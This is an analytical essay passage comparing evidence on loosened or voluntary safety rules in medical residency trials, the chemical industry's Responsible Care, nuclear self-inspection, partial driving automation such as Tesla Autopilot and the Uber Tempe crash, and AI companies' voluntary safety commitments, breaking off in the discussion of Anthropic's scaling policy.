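HealthDay (2019) reported that interns in iCOMPARE's flexible programmes slept an average of 6.85 hours a day, compared with 7.03 hours in the standard ones, a difference of about 11 minutes. In *Sleep and Alertness in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine*, Basner, Asch and colleagues (2019) found no more chronic sleep loss or sleepiness under flexible rules, but could not establish that interns were as alert as those under standard rules. An average can also hide nights with dangerously little sleep, because an intern who sleeps two hours on call and ten the next day still averages six.

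*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, a systematic review, covers 14 other studies of residents' own fatigue, six of them randomised. Some found better attention or more sleep with shorter shifts, and others found no difference.

Surgical residents saw a benefit in staying longer. In the FIRST trial, 7 percent of residents under flexible rules reported leaving during an operation because of limits on their hours, compared with 13 percent under standard rules. Those under flexible rules also less often handed over a patient while still dealing with the patient's problem.

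In iCOMPARE, interns in flexible programmes had about two and a half times the odds of being dissatisfied with their overall well-being compared with interns in standard programmes, although only about half of the interns answered that survey. Programme directors were more satisfied under flexible rules. Because the directors gained freedom in scheduling while the interns worked the shifts, neither group's opinion alone is a good guide to whether the policy worked.

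### ROSTERS: shorter shifts, more errors

A third trial, ROSTERS, tested a tighter limit. From 2013 to 2017, six pediatric intensive care units switched their second- and third-year residents between two schedules, one that included shifts of 24 hours or more and one with no shifts longer than 16 hours. Each unit spent four months adjusting to one schedule and eight months under observation, then did the same with the other. The order of the schedules was random, and each unit served as its own comparison.

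The researchers counted serious errors, meaning mistakes that harmed a patient or easily could have, because counting deaths in six units would have revealed little. Doctors followed the residents for about 72,000 hours, and nurses searched the patients' records. Two other doctors, who did not know which schedule a case came from, then judged each suspected error.

| ROSTERS | With shifts of 24 hours or more | With shifts of 16 hours at most |
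|---|---|---|
| Serious errors by residents per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors by all staff per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Residents' working hours per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Residents' sleep per week | 49.1 hours | 52.9 hours |
| Days with under four hours' sleep | 25% | 9% |

The researchers had expected shorter shifts to reduce errors. Residents on the shorter shifts slept more and did better on tests of attention, so fatigue can hardly explain why they made 23 percent more serious errors, or 53 percent more after adjustment for differences between the units and periods.

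Workload is the most likely explanation. The units shortened the shifts without hiring enough extra doctors, so each resident had nearly a third more patients. Charles Czeisler, one of the trial's leaders, said in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* that one unit had four or five patients per resident before the trial and another had ten. Errors rose at the three units with the most patients per resident and fell at the one with the fewest. If workload played no part, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that the three units where errors rose were also the three busiest. But the researchers noticed this pattern afterwards, and the trial had only six units.

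Statistical adjustment cannot show how shorter shifts would have affected errors with enough staff, because the result changes direction depending on how the number of patients per resident is grouped. When the researchers entered that number as an exact figure, shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by 46 percent. When they sorted the same numbers into four groups, the apparent reduction was 26 percent, and with three groups it became an increase of 32 percent.

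Errors that did not involve residents also rose, from about 53 to 84 per 1,000 patient-days, though the trial changed only the residents' shifts. Overloaded residents may have left more work and confusion for everyone else. The observers, who knew which schedule the unit was following, may also have recorded more errors under the new one. More frequent handovers are a less convincing explanation, because handovers increased at all six units but errors rose at only three.

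An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had the opposite result. In intensive care at one Boston hospital, residents made 36 percent more serious errors with long shifts than with short ones. That hospital added a fourth doctor to the usual three when it shortened the shifts, which kept the workload constant. (The hospital's own account turns this into 36 percent fewer errors with short shifts, but the correct figure is 26 percent.)

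A limit on hours can therefore replace one danger with another. Small trucking firms bound by an hours limit seem to have made up the time by driving faster, and residents in ROSTERS had to look after more patients at once. Lifting such a limit may do the reverse, leaving doctors more tired but with fewer patients each. FIRST and iCOMPARE may have found little difference because shift length hardly matters, or because these two effects roughly cancelled out. Neither trial collected the workload figures that would help show which explanation is right.

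### The limits that nobody suspended

The flexible programmes still had an 80-hour weekly limit, so directors could rearrange residents' long hours but not add to them. A resident who worked two 28-hour shifts in a week had only 24 hours left for the other days. Residents earn a salary, so a hospital short of staff would save money by having them work 90 or 100 hours. FIRST and iCOMPARE cannot show whether directors would refrain from doing this without the weekly limit.

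The people doing the work also had help. Residents are qualified doctors, supervised by senior physicians who can catch some of their mistakes. At Woolworths, store managers could call the company's safety specialists, who ended up coaching them well beyond the specialists' normal duties. A small firm that loses its rules may have neither a specialist to call nor a manager trained in safety.

The ACGME did not go as far as the trials, which had left the length of shifts to the programmes. In 2017, after FIRST but two years before iCOMPARE's figures on deaths came out, it replaced the 16-hour limit for interns with the same limit as for other residents, 24 hours plus up to four for handing over patients.

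## The chemical industry's voluntary safety programme

The supermarket and hospital trials suspended existing rules, whereas American chemical companies promised in the late 1980s to restrain themselves, partly in the hope of avoiding new ones. Their programme, Responsible Care, had detailed codes, but it did not require independent audits until 2005, and the trade association never expelled a member for breaking the codes. Members cut their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical firms, and possibly more slowly. They may have had fewer serious accidents, but the evidence is weak.

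### What the industry promised after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, followed. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A careful firm therefore suffered when a careless one had an accident, and could do little about it alone.

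The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) write in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that the association wanted to improve the industry's image and expected stricter regulation. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions by 2000.

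Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution and the handling of products by customers. They were mostly what Hale, Borys and Adams call process rules. For example, a company had to run a programme for reducing waste but decided how much to reduce, so in principle it could comply by using less paper in its offices.

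Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could revoke a membership but relied on embarrassment and offers of help, an approach that one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on each other.

The government did not repeal any law in return, so chemical companies still faced federal rules on pollution and workplace safety and had to report their toxic emissions. The studies of Responsible Care therefore show what a voluntary promise added to the law, but not whether it could have replaced the law.

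If the industry hoped to avoid binding rules, it mostly failed. Laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. Nobody knows whether those rules would have come sooner, or been stricter, without the programme.

### Emissions at members' plants

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

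The emissions data came from the plants' own reports to the federal Toxic Release Inventory. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the smallest spill that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

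Large plants naturally emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees, separately for each branch of the industry and each year:

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than expected for its size and branch of the industry. The researchers averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how much the firm's score improved from one year to the next.

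In the main analysis, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. A second analysis compared each firm with itself to remove lasting differences between firms, and the effect was no longer significant. But that comparison could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it didn't speed it up.

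The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing the attention of activists and regulators to non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were. If they had already made the easy reductions, that could explain their slower progress afterwards.

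### Joining for cover and slackening afterwards

A voluntary programme without outside checks can fail in two ways. It can attract the wrong members (adverse selection), because when outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, membership is most valuable to firms with something to hide. It can also lead members to make less effort on safety (moral hazard), because after an accident they can point to the programme as proof that they took safety seriously. Both problems can affect any promise that outsiders can't check, including AI companies' voluntary commitments.

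King and Lenox found some evidence of adverse selection. In 1990, members polluted more than other firms of similar size in the same branch of the industry, and they tended to work in dirtier branches. But the programme applied to every firm already in the trade association, so many of these firms had not joined it to shield themselves from criticism. Firms that joined later were not noticeably dirtier than existing members. Large firms and well-known brands were also more likely to belong, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

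Slower improvement is consistent with members slackening. A campaign group found more direct signs of neglect in 1992, when it telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. The survey shows that many plants did not keep one of their promises, but it does not show that they became more dangerous after joining.

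### Separating the programme from the firms that chose it

A simple comparison of members and non-members makes the programme look worse than it is if firms that find pollution hard to reduce are more likely to join, and better than it is if responsible firms are more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study.

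The earlier working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* gives an example. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to pollution there. Comparing many such plants with similar non-member plants gives an estimate of the programme's own effect.

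The method fails if Dow also uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana, but in this example the error would make the programme look better than it was.

The published study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average, offsetting almost four years of the industry's usual 4 percent annual decline. The earlier working paper, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no significant average effect, with a margin of error from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average, but the finding that it increased pollution is less certain because it depends on the sample and the method.

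### Accidents at members' plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result on safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They examined 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Member plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study. But members' plants also differed in size and in the hazards they handled, so the economists again looked for something that affected whether companies joined but did not affect accidents.

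They chose the share of a firm's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already forced firms to control these pollutants, so the programme's pollution code cost firms with a high share little extra, and they were more likely to join. Equipment that cleans exhaust gases should do little to prevent falls or explosions, but this assumption could be wrong, for example if firms that had to install new controls also replaced old and dangerous machinery.

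By this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. A simpler comparison of members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or about 29 percent given the members' actual accident rate.

The larger estimate is hard to believe. Member plants had about 126 accidents over the 14 years, and the estimate implies that they would have had about 237 more without the programme. It is also statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than usual, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant even at that level.

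The model's predictions are also inconsistent. It predicts that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.70 accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of safety standards related to the codes, which are only a part of all accidents. The study therefore provides some evidence of a benefit, but a poor estimate of its size.

Li and colleagues ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership. Perhaps the programme helped only in its early years, or other firms caught up. The earlier result may also have been partly chance.

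### Why accidents might fall when pollution does not

If the accident result is right, the most likely reason is that firms gain more financially from preventing accidents than from reducing pollution. A serious accident can stop production, damage the plant and lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Many of the reported pollutants were unregulated, so a firm that reduced them might gain nothing.

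Preventing accidents can also cost less than reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention to safety. Responsible Care encouraged this by making chief executives sign the annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Workers had their own reason to cooperate, since they were the ones likely to get hurt. Reducing pollution usually requires expensive new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the plant.

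This explanation fits the economists' results, but they did not test it directly. They also corrected for firms' choice to join in different ways, so an error in either correction could explain part of the contrast.

### Outside certification

The association first tried peer review. From 1996, people from other chemical companies checked whether a member had suitable management systems, but they did not audit the member's emissions or look for legal violations. When the campaigners repeated their telephone test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the required information.

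In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005. All members had to complete a first round by the end of 2007, and they must renew the certificate every three years. The industry cited such reforms in reply to King and Lenox's findings in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited their research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

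Studies have not confirmed that certification improved results. In the published version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear average effect. One likely reason is that auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and pursuing goals, not whether its emissions are below a given level. By then, most of the programme's requirements were also required by law.

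Li and colleagues studied 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010 and also found no significant effect on accidents. They suggest that firms already had enough reason of their own to prevent them. But only about 55 of the 150 accidents in their data happened at member plants. If these occurred evenly over the 16 years, about 34 came before certification and 21 after it. With so few accidents, the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than a halving of the accident rate.

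### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American nuclear companies also began to police themselves after a disaster, but under much stronger pressure. They formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had set up, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

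INPO's teams, which include staff from other nuclear companies, inspect plants and report in confidence. Each plant receives a numerical grade, which the industry's collective insurer considers when it sets premiums. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay their start-up until they had solved specific safety problems.

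The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can go further and order a shutdown. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also noted that INPO had few members and that regulation limited competition between them. INPO and the NRC both still oversee plants, and INPO wrote a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

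The NRC may have been a less fierce regulator than Rees's phrase suggests. The watchdog group POGO complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that since 1984 the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring any improvement.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, called INPO a great success, but as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. The model may be harder to apply to oil companies because they compete more directly than nuclear operators do. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned that joint action among oil companies would raise more antitrust concerns and could expose trade secrets.

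Rees credited INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Its inspections and the shutdowns it secured make some benefit plausible, but nobody can measure how much of the industry's safety record is due to INPO. Nearly all nuclear companies joined at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and they were also under federal regulation throughout.

The absence of another meltdown is not conclusive either. In 1985 an NRC commissioner said the agency had estimated about a 50 percent chance of another severe accident within 20 years. If the risk had stayed at that level, the country would still have had a one in four chance of going 40 years without one.

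## Driver assistance that relies on the driver to stay attentive

Many new cars offer partial driving automation, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. The car can check every few seconds that the driver is watching, whereas INPO's inspectors visit a nuclear plant only occasionally, but the carmaker decides how strict those checks are. Drivers pay less attention as they get used to these systems, and federal investigators linked misuse of Tesla's version to at least 13 fatal crashes. Studies of crash rates have found no convincing evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, but they can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

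### What a carmaker can build in

More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered partial automation, according to IIHS (2024), the insurers' road safety institute. The systems can't cope with many routine road features, so makers can build in several kinds of constraint:

- A barrier limits where the system works. Satellite positioning can confine it to motorways, for example.
- A rule tells the driver to keep his hands on the wheel, his eyes on the road, or both.
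- A check tests whether he does. A sensor can measure touch or turning force on the steering wheel, and a camera in the cabin can follow his eyes or head.
- A sanction follows if he doesn't respond. The warnings become more insistent, and the car may finally slow down and lock him out of the system.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe the warnings in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. If the steering wheel sensor detected no turning force, the screen showed a small grey icon of hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light. After up to 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car beeped once, then twice. If the driver still didn't respond, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and prevented the driver from turning Autopilot back on for the rest of the drive.

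A company that wants to trust its drivers more can lengthen the intervals, accept weaker proof of attention or drop the lockout. The driver must still supervise the car, but the car does less if he stops. Tesla can make such a change without new parts because it updates its cars' software remotely. The cars that Mueller and colleagues studied ran 12 different software versions during the research.

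Many automakers' safeguards were weak from the start. IIHS first rated them in March 2024 and found that none of the 14 systems met all its requirements for monitoring drivers (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*). The Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera, and the BMW system did not react when testers covered the driver's face.

### Why attention fades when the system works well

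A driver who supervises a good system has almost nothing to do, and each uneventful trip makes looking away seem safer. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviewed research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it in air traffic control, aviation and shipping as well as in cars.

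A more reliable system can therefore lead to more crashes. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and the driver misses one mistake in 1,000. The car crashes once every 100,000 miles. An improved version makes a mistake every 1,000 miles, but the driver, who now rarely sees one, misses one in 50. The car then crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as with the old version. If the driver missed only one in 200, it would crash half as often as with the old version.

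*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a study in which IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured the loss of attention by lending 29 volunteers a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. The volunteers drove in three groups as Volvo's software changed. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when they drove unassisted. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30 percent of the time from the start.

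According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, an earlier analysis found that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The volunteers chose when to switch the system on, and some may have done so because they wanted to use their phones. That could explain part of the gap between assisted and manual driving, but it doesn't easily explain why distraction grew over the month.

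### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike Autopilot, the car's experimental system was meant to do all the driving on a mapped route, but it too depended on a person to catch its mistakes. Uber had removed or restricted several other safeguards, and it restored or strengthened them when it resumed testing that December.

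| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | After December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking | Off while Uber's system drove | On |
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Delayed by one second, and not used just to soften a crash | Immediate, even if only to soften a crash |
| Operators in the car | One | Two |
| Check on the operator's attention | Rare reviews of recorded video | Monitoring in real time |
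| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

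The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held off braking for a second, without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the delay ended, the software could no longer prevent the crash, and it was designed not to brake hard in that case. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved the woman. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, and the system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test on a closed course also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber had switched the Volvo system off because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had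 no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash.

That left the operator to prevent a crash. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, a change that let Uber run more cars. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. This operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she had looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same street without incident.

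Uber prohibited operators from using phones, and its policy was to dismiss anyone who did. But supervisors rarely watched the cabin video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. In less than a year they had caught 18 operators using phones, dismissing nine and retraining the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

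The NTSB named the vehicle operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing. Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary, and the NTSB recommended making them mandatory.

Uber's cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times, but this could not have shown that one operator was enough. Even if none of those trips had involved a serious accident, the 95 percent upper bound on the serious accident rate would have been one in about 17,000 trips. At that rate, 40 cars each making five trips a day would have a serious accident about every 12 weeks. Any trips before the autumn of 2017 also had a second person in the car, so they provide little evidence about the risk with one operator.

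### What investigators found in 956 Tesla crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes involving emergency workers at the roadside. It reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The table is based on NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

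| Finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system | 75 | 1 |
| Another driver at fault, Autopilot not fully on, too little information, or other | 414 | 15 |

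The frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the crashes, investigators could work out when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of these, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 for at least ten. In a larger set of 135 crashes, 82 percent of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had nevertheless satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention. The steering wheel sensor could detect a hand but not whether the driver was looking at the road. Autopilot also resisted drivers who tried to help with the steering and then switched its own steering off, whereas the other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. In many of the cases where drivers shut off the steering by accident, cruise control kept the car moving while nobody was steering it.

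The crash counts are good evidence that the checks failed to keep some drivers attentive. They don't show how common such drivers were, because NHTSA looked only at cars that had crashed, and inattentive drivers crash in ordinary cars too. The counts also can't show that Autopilot was more dangerous than its rivals, because Tesla receives automatic reports of many serious crashes, while most other makers rely mainly on customers to report them. NHTSA therefore found a defect based on how the crashes happened, not on a comparison of crash rates.

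### The recall and the inquiry that followed

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for all models with any version of Autopilot. The company accepted that in certain circumstances the system's controls might not be sufficient for a driver who must supervise it constantly. The recall added warnings through a software update, and NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024.

The regulator then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It also asked about updates that Tesla seemed to have made outside the recall, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. Frequent updates make it hard to judge the recall by a before-and-after comparison.

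Oversight is also slower than software updates. NHTSA took more than two years to get from its first inquiry to the recall, while a maker can change the checks again with its next update.

### What drivers learn from warnings

More warnings will help only if they get drivers to watch the road. Mueller and colleagues tested this with 14 people new to partial automation, who each drove a Tesla for a month. The cars had the checks from before the recall. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 reminders, roughly one every three miles.

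By one measure, the warnings improved drivers' habits. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of warnings that escalated beyond the first reminder fell by 64 percent, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. But one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the drop may mostly reflect how that driver changed.

By other measures, the drivers learned to satisfy the sensor while paying less attention. First reminders became 26 percent more frequent. In the periods around these reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and last weeks, and the share spent on things other than driving rose by nine points. Drivers also took their hands off again sooner after a warning stopped, and some nudged the wheel with a knee.

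The sensor was also a poor measure of good behaviour. In about half of the cases the researchers could judge, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder appeared but was not turning it enough to register. The reminder also distracted drivers because it appeared on the central screen. They looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before a first reminder but only 56 percent during it.

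The effect on safety is unclear. Long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, so a driver who responds to every reminder may be safer than one who ignores them. But if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them may do little for safety. The study had no group that drove without reminders, so it can't show whether these drivers would have been even less attentive otherwise. It also had only 14 participants, 12 of them men, which is too few to represent Tesla's customers.

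In a survey of regular users, around 40 percent of those with Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise said their system had at some point locked them out, switching off and not restarting, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* reports that the vast majority of users who had received reminders found them helpful.

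Carmakers can also keep drivers involved by letting them steer a little without switching the system off. Unlike a warning, this gives the driver something to do. In another survey, owners of cars that allow this were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. The survey relied on drivers' own predictions of what they would do, and owners of different makes may differ in other ways.

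### Why Tesla's safety figures are hard to compare

Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot. *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) reports that Noah Goodall independently adjusted these rates for the amount of motorway driving and found a smaller advantage for Autopilot than Tesla's figures had shown.

The type of road matters because people use these systems mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. In 2021, American interstates carried 26 percent of all miles driven but had only 10 percent of the crashes. Crashes per mile were therefore about three times as frequent on other roads:

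(0.90 / 0.74) / (0.10 / 0.26) ≈ 3.2

Suppose 90 percent of miles driven with a system on are on interstates, compared with 20 percent of miles driven with it off. At these rates, there would be less than half as many crashes per mile with the system on, even if it had no effect on safety.

People who often use Autopilot may also be younger or more careful than those who seldom use it. The same person may switch it on in easy traffic and drive manually in heavy rain. Adjusting for the type of road doesn't remove these differences.

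The definition of a crash can distort the comparison further. Tesla usually counts crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat belt tensioner. Only 18 percent of police-reported crashes set off an airbag, so comparing airbag crashes in one group of cars with all police-reported crashes in another would make the first group look more than five times as safe. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because a car can't send crash data if it has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

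### Crash rates in cars with partial automation

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS avoided some of these problems by comparing cars of the same model with and without the equipment. She used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, counted only the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent, and adjusted for distance driven and drivers' age and sex.

Her results for the Nissan Rogue at first looked good for partial automation. Cars with Nissan's system had 62 percent fewer crashes into the car in front than cars with no crash-avoidance features. Cars with only automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had 54 percent fewer. The full system therefore seemed to prevent about a sixth of the crashes that remained with those two features alone.

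Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. The apparent benefit was just as large there, so something else about the cars or their drivers probably caused it. One possible cause was the headlights, since cars with partial automation were more likely to have the better of Nissan's two types, and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. She found no significant benefit from partial automation in BMW cars on any type of road.

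A comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise found no meaningful difference in crash risk on motorways. Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. This could be a sign of safer driving, but hard braking is only an indirect measure of crash risk.

These studies record whether a car had the system but not whether it was on when the car crashed. If drivers used it for a fifth of their motorway miles and it cut crashes by 25 percent while on, the total for equipped cars would fall by only 5 percent. A 25 percent increase in crashes with the system on would be just as hard to detect. The Nissan and BMW systems also required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so the results don't show how safe a system would be without that requirement.

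## AI companies that loosened their own safety commitments

No American regulator oversees the safety of the most capable AI models the way federal regulators oversee cars through recalls, and since 2023 the companies that build these models have mostly written their own safety rules. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew one of the strictest, a pledge to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI still paused some of their work several times later that year, usually after something had gone wrong. There is no good evidence yet on whether the looser commitments made AI more dangerous.

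### What the companies promised governments

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in its commentary *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would have tested their models anyway, and that the commitments did not specify what the tests would involve or who would do them.

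In May 2024, at the time of an AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to write policies on how they would assess risk and the thresholds at which they would act. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No outside body could punish a company for breaking the 2023 or 2024 promises. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* still called the voluntary commitments a good first step, because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let lawmakers see possible policies in use.

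In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023. They checked each company's public disclosures against detailed criteria for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 52 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

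These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about its methods would score zero, and a company with a high score might have done the same things without having promised to. The study is therefore good evidence that the public could not confirm many of the promises, but weaker evidence of how many the companies broke.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

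Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul promises. The policy dealt with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model crossed a capability threshold, for example by becoming able to help people make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place.

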